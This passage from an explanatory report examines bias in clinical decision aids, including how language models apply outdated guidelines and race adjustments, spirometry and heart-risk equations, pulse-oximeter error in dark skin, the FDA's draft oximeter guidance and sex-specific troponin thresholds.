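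The best evidence on how newer models handle changed rules in general comes from Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They collected 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines, gave 14 models the old recommendation along with evidence from the new guideline, and asked for the updated recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases. Its answer was clinically correct in 91.6%, but included everything that had changed in only 77.9%. A similar gap between knowing about a revision and applying it therefore appeared even when the model was given evidence from the new guideline.

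Outdated rules probably caused only a minority of these failures. The researchers analysed errors in detail only for a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers. It more often left out a condition or misstated the strength of the recommendation. Incomplete answers can also be harmless. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the small model's answers and judged 144 incomplete, but only 61 of those clinically incorrect.

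### Lung function

Medical societies have recently withdrawn race adjustments in several areas, including kidney function and spirometry, a test that measures how much air a patient blows out. Clinics compare the spirometry result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and usually call it abnormal if it falls in the bottom 5% for healthy people.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, trace an early version of the race adjustment for lung function to a 1974 study of asbestos workers, which proposed a correction factor of 1.132 between White and Black men. From 2005, the American and European respiratory societies recommended separate reference values by race. The values for Black patients were lower, so the same test result looked healthier if the patient was Black. The societies now recommend a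 single reference for everyone, GLI-Global, which gives equal weight to four racial groups.

*Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (Zavorsky, Elkinany and colleagues, 2025) applied race-specific and race-neutral references to 9,147 patients at one Californian centre. The researchers looked for a restrictive pattern, in which a person breathes out less air in total than expected but shows no signs of blocked airways. Of 976 Black patients, 153 had this pattern under the race-specific reference and 278 under the race-neutral one, so the choice of reference changed the reading for about 13% of them. A decision aid that still used the race-specific reference would not report the pattern in those 125 people.

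Researchers disagree about whether these people have a lung disease. Zavorsky and colleagues count them as false alarms, but only because they treated the race-specific reference as correct. They did not measure total lung capacity, which could have confirmed the diagnosis. Other researchers, who saw a similar rise, concluded that the old reference had missed cases.

Researchers disagree about why average lung volumes differ between racial groups. If the cause is pollution, dangerous work and poverty, a lower reference value for Black patients treats damage as normal, but if it is body shape, a single reference labels healthy people as sick. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that using GLI-Global, a single reference, amounts to assuming that social and environmental harm explains 62% of the gap between Black and White Americans in the air they can blow out in one second. Their earlier research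 estimated the share at about 26%. However, several studies have found that Black and White patients who can blow out the same volume of air have the same risk of death, which favours a single standard for clinical care.

How well a reference predicts outcomes is a weak basis for choosing between references. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show this with a deliberately bad reference that assigned everyone the same expected volume, regardless of age, sex or height. It predicted deaths within ten years better than either real reference did (AUROC 0.79, compared with 0.64 for GLI-Global and 0.60 for the race-specific version). This is probably because older people have smaller volumes and die sooner, so a score that isn't corrected for age predicts death very well.

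The new race-neutral reference can also lead to Black patients missing treatment. Zavorsky and colleagues cite an experiment that randomly assigned surgeons to see lung results with or without the race correction. Those who saw the race-neutral results were less likely to recommend a potentially curative lung cancer operation for Black patients, because the expected lung function after surgery looked worse. When a patient's result falls between the two references' limits, a decision aid should therefore show which reference it used and what the result would have been under the other.

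Han and colleagues also ran their experiment on lung volumes, and all three models gave lower figures for Black patients. For men, the reduction in the total volume they could breathe out was 0.44 litres in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.24 in Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.01 in GPT-4, although GPT-4's reduction for women was 0.16 litres. Gemini made almost no race adjustment in its kidney estimates but a clear one in its lung estimates, so a model that passes a test on one retired rule may well fail on another.

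These lung results are harder to interpret than the kidney results. The prompt asked the models to estimate a person's lung volume, and Black Americans have lower volumes on average, so a lower estimate for a Black person may accurately reflect that average. It becomes a race adjustment when a clinic uses it as the normal value for judging the patient.

### Heart risk

US doctors have also changed how they estimate a patient's risk of heart disease. From 2013, guidelines told them to use the Pooled Cohort Equations, which included the patient's race and were based on studies that enrolled people between 1968 and 1990. In March 2026, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology replaced them with the PREVENT equations in their cholesterol guideline. Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, an opinion piece by the physician LaShyra Nolen, welcomes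 the change. PREVENT draws on data from 6 million patients and covers ages 30 to 79, where the old equations covered 40 to 75. It leaves out race and includes kidney health and the patient's postal code. A decision aid cannot turn the old equations into PREVENT by ignoring race, because PREVENT has different inputs and was fitted to different people.

It is unknown whether language models apply the race term from the Pooled Cohort Equations. Han and colleagues tested heart risk with 20 risk factors that did not include race. Their results do show that a model's risk estimates can be far too high. When they applied the formula that imitates GPT-4 to 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, it ranked them by risk slightly better than the Pooled Cohort Equations did. But it predicted an average ten-year risk of 13.7%, and only 6.4% went on to have a heart attack or stroke.

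### How a model could learn that a rule has changed

Language models learn from text that includes two decades of articles, textbooks and calculators that used race in the kidney equation. Superseded articles aren't marked as superseded, so a model has to learn from newer and scarcer text that the rule changed.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested whether language models choose current medical recommendations over outdated ones. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about differences between newer and older guidelines. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% and one of the other wrong answers 2.9%, so most of its wrong answers were recommendations from older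 guidelines.

Guan and colleagues found that models' accuracy declined steadily as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cut-off date. They suggest that new recommendations appear less often in the training text than long-established ones. If so, a model trained in late 2026 may still use the Pooled Cohort Equations, even though its training text will include the March 2026 heart guideline, because much more of that text is about the equations.

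Letting models look things up has had mixed results as a remedy. In Guan and colleagues' tests, giving models search tools had effects on accuracy ranging from a 3% loss to a 14% gain. Zeng and colleagues supplied the new evidence directly and still found many incomplete answers. Telling their small model to prioritize the revised evidence reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not significantly increase the share that were complete.

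Outdated advice can also persuade a doctor who checks the model's reasoning, because real trials may support it. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may defend an old cancer treatment with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. One of its examples is sacituzumab govitecan, a drug that a European guideline stopped recommending for advanced urothelial cancer (which usually starts in the bladder) after the drug lost its US approval for that use.

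A model has to apply the current version of each medical equation rather than a blanket rule against using race, because medical societies have removed race from some equations and kept it in others. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite a count of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. Societies have removed it from the main equations for kidney function, lung function, heart risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two other societies kept it in calculators for chest surgery and for fractures caused by osteoporosis, because they judged that removing it would reduce accuracy too much and be unfair to underserved groups.

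### Why deleting race from the inputs is not enough

Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026), in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, argue that withholding a patient's race from a decision aid does not remove the bias introduced by race correction, because the data used to train the aid already contain the effects of past corrections. They consider four ways in which race correction enters a clinical model, and conclude that withholding race fails in all four. The kidney equation can illustrate most of these cases.

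The first is a variable already corrected for race. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its 2015 records to predict kidney failure, using eGFR as an input. Two patients of the same age and sex, with the same creatinine, have recorded eGFRs of 52 and 60 because the second was listed as Black. Deleting the race column would not change either eGFR. The hospital could recalculate both from the original creatinine, but its records would still reflect the care doctors gave based on the old values. If doctors referred the second patient to a specialist two years later because 60 looked safe, a model trained on past referrals will learn that delay.

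Removing race as an explicit input, the obvious fix in the second case, may not work because a model can infer race from other information, as in the third case. According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, some AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, although a human reader would see no sign of race in the image. If race helped to predict the outcomes in the training data, such a model can keep using it after developers delete the race column.

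In the fourth case, each race has a separate model. The simplest fix would be to use one group's model for everybody. Some laboratories did the equivalent with the 2009 equation, which made their estimates for Black patients too low. Abdalla and colleagues call for fixes that suit each situation, and for models whose reasoning outsiders can inspect.

Hiding race from a language model would stop the behaviour that Han and colleagues measured, since the model could not respond differently to descriptions that differ only by race. But the model could still use the 2009 equation, as two of the three example replies for the White woman apparently did. Hiding race would also prevent the model from giving a useful reminder that a Black patient may be owed transplant waiting time.

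## Pulse oximeters that overestimate oxygen in dark skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines light through it to estimate the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. This estimate, called SpO2, tends to be higher in people with dark skin than in people with light skin who have the same blood oxygen level. Unlike the old kidney equation and lung references, the oximeter has no explicit race adjustment that a committee could find and remove.

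Clinicians have to draw blood from an artery to measure the true percentage, SaO2, so they base many decisions on the oximeter's estimate alone. The main danger is occult hypoxemia, in which SaO2 is below 88% while the oximeter shows 92% or more. At about 88%, small further drops in oxygen pressure start to cause large drops in the oxygen the blood delivers. A patient in this state may need urgent treatment despite the acceptable reading.

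### How an oximeter turns light into a percentage

Blood that is rich in oxygen absorbs less red light than blood that is poor in it, and slightly more infrared light. An oximeter therefore has two light-emitting diodes (LEDs), one red and one infrared, and a sensor that picks up the light after it has passed through the finger. Each heartbeat pushes a little more arterial blood into the finger, and the light reaching the sensor dips. The device compares the dips in the two colours:

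R = (ΔT_red / T_red) / (ΔT_IR / T_IR)

T is the average amount of light that gets through over many heartbeats, and ΔT is the change during one heartbeat. A simple formula then converts R into the displayed percentage:

SpO2 = C1 − C2 × R

To find the constants C1 and C2, manufacturers have healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers record R and take arterial blood samples. With the rough textbook values C1 = 110 and C2 = 25, an R of 0.68 gives a reading of 93% and an R of 0.64 gives 94%.

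Dividing each dip by the average does not fully cancel out the effect of skin. It would if melanin, the pigment in skin, blocked the same share of every wavelength of red light. Blocking half, for example, would halve both the dip and the average, and R would stay the same. But as Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) explain in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, an LED emits a band of wavelengths, typically more than 20 nanometres wide, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly than the longer ones. Red light that has crossed dark skin therefore contains a larger share of long wavelengths, at which oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood look more alike. This lowers R and raises the reading.

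Some of this shift happens in almost everyone with melanin, which is nearly all people. Calibration corrects for it in people whose skin resembles the volunteers'. According to Benner and colleagues, about 85% of the people in a typical calibration study have light skin, so the constants suit light skin and give readings that are too high in dark skin. Calibrating on mostly dark-skinned volunteers would instead give readings that are too low in light skin.

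Benner and colleagues conclude that recruiting different volunteers can only change who gets the inaccurate readings. They propose replacing LEDs with single-wavelength light sources, such as laser diodes, and estimate that this would cut occult hypoxemia by 83% in Black patients and 65% in White patients. They got these figures by drawing a straight line through the average errors of two groups and extending it to skin with no melanin, so the figures are forecasts, not measurements from a real device.

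Other specialists consider the physics less settled. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* describes a critique by Michael Lipnick, of the Hypoxia Research Laboratory at the University of California San Francisco, and colleagues. They write that there is still no consensus on exactly how skin interacts with oximeters or why pigment seems to affect only some models.

### Evidence from hospital records

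The first reports of the problem appeared nearly 40 years ago, but it drew wide attention only in late 2020, when hospitals were using oximeters to decide which Covid-19 patients to admit and treat. Michael Sjoding and colleagues gathered nearly 50,000 pairs of oximeter and arterial measurements from the records of US hospital patients. In the 13,261 pairs they analyzed with oximeter readings between 92% and 96%, the rate of occult hypoxemia was 11.4% for Black patients and 3.4% for White patients, according to *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024).

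Parr and colleagues combined that study with 14 others, for a total of 732,505 pairs of measurements from 207,464 hospital patients. They calculated the results in two ways:

| | Black patients | White patients | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with occult hypoxemia | 9.5% | 6.4% | 1.67 (1.47–1.90) |
| Share of paired measurements showing it | 6.0% | 2.5% | 2.31 (1.70–3.14) |

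The ratios come from comparisons within each study, so they differ slightly from ratios calculated from the first two columns. The researchers combined patients of other non-White groups because there were few of them, and this combined group had a rate 1.39 times that of White patients.

Nearly all the studies found a difference in the same direction, but the rates varied widely. Parr and colleagues calculate that the rate among Black patients in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from 1% to 52%. Some of this spread comes from differing definitions, since the review included studies that counted any oximeter reading above 88% as falsely reassuring. Hospitals also use different oximeters and treat different patients. A hospital can expect more occult hypoxemia among its Black patients, but it cannot assume its own rate is 9.5%.

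The evidence that these errors harm Black patients more than others is weaker. In one US study of Covid-19 patients with undetected low oxygen, doctors took longer to recognise that Black patients qualified for treatment. Among patients eventually recognised as eligible, the median delay was about two hours longer for Black patients than for White patients. In another study, occult hypoxemia was associated with 36% higher odds of death in intensive care and about three times the odds after surgery, but this association did not differ significantly between racial groups. Parr and colleagues judge the evidence on racial differences in harm insufficient for firm conclusions. They also found no studies of outpatients, although many people now use oximeters at home.

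### Race is a poor substitute for skin tone

Hospital records usually include a patient's race but not their skin colour. In *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, Marlar, Knabe and colleagues (2024) had both for 579 patients at a Californian hospital. Skin colour was available because the patients had taken part in trials in which staff compared each person's skin with pictures of hands numbered from 0 (no pigment) to 10 (darkest). Black patients' scores ranged from 1 to 9, with a median of 6, and White patients' from 1 to 6, with a median of 2. A warning based on recorded race would therefore treat some people with the same skin tone differently.

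Marlar and colleagues found no clinically important link between skin tone and oximeter error, but only 25 of the patients had a skin-tone score of 6 or more. Occult hypoxemia appeared in 20 of 4,030 measurements, too few to compare groups. The study also tested only one type of oximeter, made by Masimo, which had sponsored the trials the patients came from. These limits make the study weak evidence that oximeters work equally well on dark skin, though it is good evidence that race and skin tone differ.

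A larger study, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service (NHS) had given to Covid-19 patients for use at home. Between June 2022 and August 2024, the researchers recruited 903 patients on ventilators in 24 intensive care units, deliberately including many with dark skin. Staff put two of the oximeters on each patient's fingers just before taking a routine arterial blood sample, which produced 11,018 pairs of measurements. They measured skin tone on the back of the hand with a spectrophotometer, a device that records colour as numbers, and expressed it as an angle that is positive for light skin and negative for very dark skin.

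At the same SaO2, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin (−44°) than for one with light skin (46°). This small difference had a large effect around the home scheme's thresholds. The scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less. Martin and colleagues calculated how often each oximeter model would have given no prompt to seek help, by showing more than 94%, when SaO2 was really 92% or less. Depending on the model, this happened 1.2% to 26.9% of the time in light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% of the time in dark skin.

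The choice of oximeter mattered as much as skin tone. The best oximeter missed fewer cases of low oxygen in people with dark skin than the worst one missed in people with light skin. Oximeters that generally read low missed fewer cases but gave more false alarms. Because oximeters read higher on dark skin, they missed more cases there and gave fewer false alarms.

All five oximeter models read too high when SaO2 was low and too low when SaO2 was high. Because darker skin raises the reading, it made the error worse in patients with low SaO2 but could make the reading more accurate in patients with high SaO2. A test that averages errors over mostly well-oxygenated people could easily miss the larger error in dark-skinned patients with low SaO2.

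The study tested home oximeters on critically ill patients, who often have poor circulation in their fingers, so the exact error rates may not apply to people using the devices at home or to the more expensive oximeters in hospitals. Fewer than 100 of the 5,656 arterial samples had an SaO2 below 88%, so the study could estimate occult hypoxemia only roughly. It does rule out race as the explanation for its main finding in one respect, because the researchers compared patients by measured skin tone rather than recorded ethnicity.

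### How likely a reading of 94% is to hide dangerously low oxygen

An average error of about one point sounds too small to explain a doubling of occult hypoxemia. Benner and colleagues show how it can, with a formula for the chance that SaO2 is below 88% at a given oximeter reading:

P = 1 − Φ((SpO2 − 88 − μ)/σ)

The symbols mean the following:

- μ is the average error of the oximeter, in percentage points. It is positive if the oximeter reads too high.
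- σ is the standard deviation of the error, which measures how much the error varies from one reading to the next.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point.

Benner and colleagues took the values from Parr and colleagues' pooled data. For Black patients μ is 1.16 and σ is 4.48, and for White patients μ is 0.44 and σ is 3.80. At a reading of 94%, the calculation for a Black patient is:

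1 − Φ((94 − 88 − 1.16)/4.48) = 1 − Φ(1.08) ≈ 0.14

For a White patient it is:

1 − Φ((94 − 88 − 0.44)/3.80) = 1 − Φ(1.46) ≈ 0.07

The same reading therefore carries a 14% chance of occult hypoxemia in a Black patient and a 7% chance in a White patient. The formula gives these results at other readings:

| Oximeter reading | Chance that SaO2 is below 88%, Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
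| 92% | 26% | 17% |
| 94% | 14% | 7% |
| 96% | 6% | 2% |
| 98% | 2% | 0.6% |

A Black patient would need a reading of nearly 96% to have the same 7% risk as a White patient at 94%. Subtracting the extra average error from Black patients' readings would close only about half of this gap. If μ falls to 0.44 and σ stays at 4.48, the risk at a reading of 94% is still about 11%. The other half of the gap comes from the greater variability of the errors, which no fixed correction can remove. Parr and colleagues are sceptical of such corrections for a similar reason, and point to their controversial history. A correction by race would also repeat the mistake of the kidney equation, because it would apply a group average to people whose skin tones vary widely.

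The formula assumes that errors are normally distributed, with the same average and spread at every oxygen level, but Martin and colleagues found that the error changes with SaO2. It uses one average error for all oximeters, although models differ greatly. It also doesn't account for how common low oxygen is in the group being tested. A healthy person at home with a reading of 94% is much less likely to have an SaO2 of 87% than someone with severe pneumonia and the same reading, because very few healthy people have oxygen that low.

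The results depend heavily on σ, and estimates of σ vary. Parr and colleagues also report pooled figures from studies with data from 1990 to 2020. The average errors in those studies were similar to the newer ones (1.52 for Black patients and 0.55 for White patients), but the standard deviations were only 1.68 and 1.55. With those values, the chance of occult hypoxemia at a reading of 94% is about 0.4% for Black patients and 0.02% for White patients. One likely reason is that the newer figures come mostly from hospital records, where the two measurements can be up to ten minutes apart and the recorded times can be wrong. Some of the apparent oximeter error may therefore be a real change in the patient's oxygen between measurements. The 14% and 7% are best read as the chances in noisy, routine hospital data.

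Benner and colleagues check their model by averaging its predictions over the readings that hospital patients typically have. The model predicts occult hypoxemia in 5.4% of Black patients' readings and 2.6% of White patients', a ratio of 2.1. They compare this with 1.84 from Parr and colleagues, which they call a relative risk but is an odds ratio adjusted for other differences between patients. The ratio of 2.31 for paired measurements is more comparable, and it is also fairly close to the model's ratio. The agreement shows that a small bias and a somewhat wider spread are enough to produce the observed gap, but it is not independent confirmation, since the model's inputs came from many of the same studies.

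### A model that predicts unreliable readings

The formula needs only three numbers, so any monitor could compute it and warn the clinician. However, that warning would depend on recorded race and leave out everything else known about the patient. Sato, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model to predict discrepancies*, tried to build a more specific model that uses ordinary bedside data to estimate whether an oximeter is reading too high, so that staff can decide when to take an arterial sample.

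They developed it on the eICU database, which holds intensive care records from 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Of 70,304 pairs of oximeter and arterial measurements, they discarded 44,330 because the two were more than ten minutes apart. After they had also removed outliers and incomplete records, 19,804 pairs from 4,781 admissions remained. The model's inputs were:

- age, sex, body mass index and race;
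- temperature, heart rate, mean blood pressure, breathing rate and SpO2;
- whether the patient was on a ventilator;
- whether the patient was receiving vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

The model had to predict whether SpO2 was at least 3 percentage points above SaO2, which was true of 5,231 pairs, or 26%. This outcome is much broader than occult hypoxemia because it includes patients who need no treatment, such as one with an SpO2 of 99% and an SaO2 of 96%. The median oximeter reading among the overestimates was 99%, so even a correct warning would often concern a patient with plenty of oxygen.

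Sato and colleagues trained three types of model on a random 80% of the pairs and tested them on the rest. XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, performed best, with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for a single decision tree and 0.57 for logistic regression. The researchers then tested the XGBoost model on 9,339 pairs from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where its AUROC was 0.56, barely better than guessing. When they refitted the model on that hospital's records from 2008 to 2013 and tested it on records from 2014 to 2019, the AUROC rose to 0.70.

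The tool for detecting unreliable readings therefore had a mismatch of its own, because it was trained on data from more than 200 hospitals but failed at a new one. The researchers have put their model on a public web page, where a clinician can enter a patient's details and get a probability. The page gives the same probability for the same details, whether the clinician's hospital resembles those in the training data or is one where the model hardly works.

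The original 0.73 may be too high, which would exaggerate the fall. The data contained about four pairs per admission, so a random split can put measurements from one patient into both the training and the test data. A flexible model can then score well partly by matching test measurements to patients in the training data. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that repeated measurements may have biased their results. But the score of 0.70 on data from later years in Boston suggests that the model can learn something real about local conditions.

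The make of oximeter was one local condition missing from the model's data. Martin and colleagues found that error rates differed greatly between oximeter models, and Parr and colleagues note that electronic records contain too little information about the devices to study their effect. The data also included race but not skin tone, and race was a weak guide to overestimation. SpO2 was at least 3 points too high in 25% of measurements from White patients, 29% from Hispanic patients, 31% from Black patients and 42% from Asian patients. Because White patients supplied most of the data, they accounted for 83% of these overestimates, so an alert that fired only for patients with dark skin would have missed most of them.

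The model relied heavily on vital signs. Low body temperature, low blood pressure and fast breathing all made an overestimate more likely, probably because many of these patients had poor blood flow to the fingers. These signs change from hour to hour, so a warning based on them would repeat less often than one based on skin tone. Accuracy within one patient also seems to vary over a day, so an arterial sample in the morning does not show that the oximeter will be right in the evening. Parr and colleagues describe an analysis of 30,000 paired readings from US veterans' hospitals, in which Black patients whose first oximeter reading of the day was accurate were still more likely than White patients to have occult hypoxemia at a later reading.

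Local retraining is feasible in an intensive care unit, where staff regularly take arterial samples and can compare them with oximeter readings. It is much harder on an ordinary ward and practically impossible for patients at home, who have no arterial samples. False readings are also most likely to go unnoticed in those two settings.

A simpler warning may therefore be more useful for now. If a patient is breathless or confused and the oximeter shows 93%, a decision aid could display a warning that the reading may be several points too high, that this risk is greater in dark skin or with cold hands, and that an arterial sample would show whether the reading is accurate. Martin and colleagues advise clinicians to give more weight to trends than to single readings, especially in patients with darker skin. Another proposal would raise the target range for everyone from 92–96% to 94–98%, which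 requires no information about race or skin. Parr and colleagues warn that this would give some patients more oxygen than they need.

### When other models use the reading

Many decision aids take SpO2 as an input, including models that predict which hospital patients will deteriorate. As the previous section explained, a model may still use race after race is removed from its inputs. It could also do so through oximeter readings, because their errors vary with skin colour.

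In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) trained models to guess patients' recorded race from vital signs in the first 24 hours of intensive care. They matched 844 Black patients with 844 White patients from the eICU database on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The best model using heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation reached an AUROC of 0.74.

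The researchers then left out blood pressure. A model given oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate predicted race with an AUROC of 0.72. When they replaced the oximeter readings with arterial values, the AUROC fell to 0.60. The arterial values were almost the same in both groups, typically 97.6% for Black patients and 97.4% for White patients, but the oximeter typically showed 99% and 98%. Much of the information about race therefore came from the device, though not all of it, since 0.60 is still above chance. Switching between an arm cuff and an arterial line for blood pressure made almost no difference (0.64 and 0.63).

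A model that uses SpO2 can go wrong in two ways. The first is that the oximeter's error can delay an alarm. Suppose an early-warning tool alerts a doctor when SpO2 falls to 92%. If the oximeter reads one percentage point higher in a patient with dark skin, that patient's oxygen has to fall a point further before the tool alerts the doctor, even though the tool makes no reference to race.

The second depends on what the model learned from. A flexible model that can partly infer race could correct for the oximeter if its training data showed that Black patients with a reading of 94% did worse than White patients with the same reading. But if developers trained it to predict what doctors did, such as giving oxygen, it would learn any delays that faulty readings had caused, just as a model trained on past kidney referrals would. Developers cannot tell which has happened from the inputs alone,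 so they have to compare the model's predictions with true outcomes, such as arterial oxygen or death, separately for each group. Velichkovska and colleagues suggest that developers keep data on race for such audits. Developers cannot realistically delete SpO2 instead, because clinicians cannot do without vital signs.

Sleep studies commonly use a standard rule based on oximeter readings to judge the severity of sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops or becomes shallow during the night. A study from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, compared oxygen-based scoring with direct measurements of airflow. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that the oxygen-based method detected roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events in Black participants than in White participants. A constant error would not change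 the size of the measured drops in oxygen, so if the software looked only at those drops, an error that grows as oxygen falls, as in the NHS devices, would explain the result better. Oxygen may also have actually fallen less during some of these events. In either case, a program that uses the event count to rate apnoea as "mild" or "severe" would carry the difference into its ratings without flagging it.

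### The FDA's draft guidance

The best remedy for a biased measurement would be a better device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical oximeters before they go on sale. Its 2013 guidance recommended testing each one on at least ten healthy adults. It recommended that at least two of them, or 15% if that was more, have "darkly pigmented" skin, but it did not define the term.

In January 2025 the agency published a draft replacement, FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The draft recommends:

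- at least 150 healthy participants and 3,000 pairs of oximeter and arterial measurements, covering SaO2 from 70% to 100%;
- at least a quarter of participants in each of three skin-tone groups, which researchers assign by comparing the forehead with a ten-step colour chart;
- an instrument reading of skin colour for every participant, with at least half of the darkest group below a set value;
- labels that report the average error for each skin-tone group.

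An oximeter would also have to perform similarly on light and dark skin. According to Medical Brief, the difference in average error would have to be less than 3.5 percentage points when SaO2 is 70% to 85%, and less than 1.5 points when it is 85% to 100%. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA also wants manufacturers to check oximeters it has already cleared, and that it plans to publish a list of devices that perform equally well across skin tones.

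Martin and colleagues doubt that the limit of 1.5 points is strict enough. It is close to the largest difference they found among the NHS devices, which was associated with many more missed cases in dark skin. Benner and colleagues' formula supports their concern, since an oximeter just inside the limit could still double the risk of occult hypoxemia. If an oximeter had an average error of zero in light skin and 1.5 points in dark skin, with a standard deviation of 3.80 in both, the chance of occult hypoxemia at a reading of 94% would be about 6% in light skin and 12% in dark skin.

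The older test of overall accuracy is even less sensitive to skin tone. It uses the root mean square error, √(μ² + σ²), which combines the average error (μ) and the spread of the errors (σ). In the hospital figures for Black patients, this is 4.63, and eliminating the average error of 1.16 would lower it only to 4.48. The draft tightens this test, but a manufacturer could improve its score much more by reducing random error than by removing a bias against dark skin.

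Lipnick and colleagues call the draft a significant improvement, but object that its colour chart relies on the judgement of the person holding it. They calculate that a study could meet every criterion even if only 12.5% of its participants had objectively dark skin. The draft also still lets manufacturers warm volunteers' hands, which improves blood flow and can make an oximeter look more accurate than it will be on a patient with cold fingers. It does not require tests on patients. Lipnick and colleagues expect that only one or two manufacturers could soon afford studies of 150 people, so prices might rise and some devices might disappear from the market. They would let companies justify smaller studies, since the number of participants needed depends on how variable a device is.

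They also doubt that longer package inserts would help, because clinicians rarely read them. They suggest printing a code on the device that links to its test results. Such a link could give a decision aid the information that Sato and colleagues' model lacked, if hospitals also recorded which oximeter produced each reading.

The FDA had not issued a final version of the guidance by early December 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a list of documents planned by the agency's medical devices centre, described it only as "under construction". According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), finalising it is now a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, so the agency will publish it if resources permit. Even the final version will be a recommendation that manufacturers do not have to follow, and hospitals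 will be able to keep using the oximeters they already own.

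## Separate troponin thresholds for women and men

A laboratory can move a badly placed threshold by changing a number in its computer, whereas a hospital with biased oximeters needs new devices. One example is the threshold in the blood test for heart attack, which measures cardiac troponin, a group of proteins that help heart muscle contract. Damaged heart muscle cells release troponin into the blood, and laboratories measure one of two forms, troponin I or troponin T. After a heart attack, the level starts to rise within two to three hours, peaks after 12 to 24 hours and can stay high for weeks, according to the current international standard for diagnosis, *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, by Mills, Newby and colleagues.

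Researchers measured troponin in people without known heart disease or risk factors and set the threshold at the 99th percentile, the level that only 1 in 100 of these people exceed. They could not test which threshold gave the most correct diagnoses, because doctors cannot confirm a heart attack fully independently of troponin. Most blood tests use the 97.5th percentile, but the limit for troponin is stricter because many other conditions, such as kidney disease and sepsis, also raise troponin levels.

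A result above the threshold means the heart muscle is injured, which can have various causes. To diagnose a heart attack, doctors also need a rise or fall in the level between samples and evidence that the heart was short of blood, such as chest pain or changes on an electrocardiogram (ECG).

The first troponin tests usually could not detect the protein in healthy people, so they could not show whether levels differed between healthy women and men. High-sensitivity tests detect it in more than half of healthy people and have shown that the 99th percentile for troponin is lower in women. Mair (2026), in *Clinical Gray Zones of Cardiac Troponin Interpretation in the Emergency Department*, gives women's smaller hearts as an obvious explanation and adds that sex hormones may contribute. A 99th percentile calculated from both sexes together falls between the two separate values, so it is too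 high for women and too low for men. For Abbott's ARCHITECT high-sensitivity troponin I test, *Cardiac Troponin Thresholds and Kinetics to Differentiate Myocardial Injury and Myocardial Infarction* gives limits of 16 ng/L for women, 34 ng/L for men and 26 ng/L for both sexes combined.

### Two patients between the thresholds

Suppose a woman arrives with chest pain and a troponin of 12 ng/L, which rises to 20 three hours later. Under the shared threshold of 26, both results are normal and she is not classified as having heart muscle injury. But the second result is above the women's threshold of 16. Under that threshold, she meets the criteria for a heart attack, because her troponin is rising and her symptoms suggest poor blood flow to the heart.

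A man with chest pain has troponin results of 29 and then 30. The shared threshold classifies him as having heart muscle injury, probably long-standing because the level is steady. Under the men's threshold of 34, he would not be classified as having injury. If his troponin had instead risen from 12 to 30, sending him home would have been unwise under either threshold. Mair notes that changes within the normal range can be a sign of poor blood flow and may warrant more tests.

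These limits apply to only one test. Manufacturers do not calibrate their troponin tests to a common standard, so the same printed number can mean different things in different hospitals. *A Wearable Infrared Sensor for Detecting Non-ST Segment Elevation Acute Coronary Syndromes* lists the limits for tests that its study sites used, including the two below the Abbott test in this table:

| Test | Limit for women | Limit for men | A woman's result of 20 | A man's result of 30 |
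|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott ARCHITECT, troponin I | 16 | 34 | Too high | Normal |
| Siemens Atellica, troponin I | 39 | 54 | Normal | Normal |
| Roche Elecsys, fifth generation, troponin T | 14 | 22 | Too high | Too high |

Troponin limits can also become outdated when the test changes. According to Mair, the sixth generation of the troponin T test gives results about two to four times higher than the fifth, so the published fifth-generation limits do not apply to it. A decision aid that accounts for the patient's sex but not for which test the laboratory uses could therefore apply the wrong limit.

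### The High-STEACS trial

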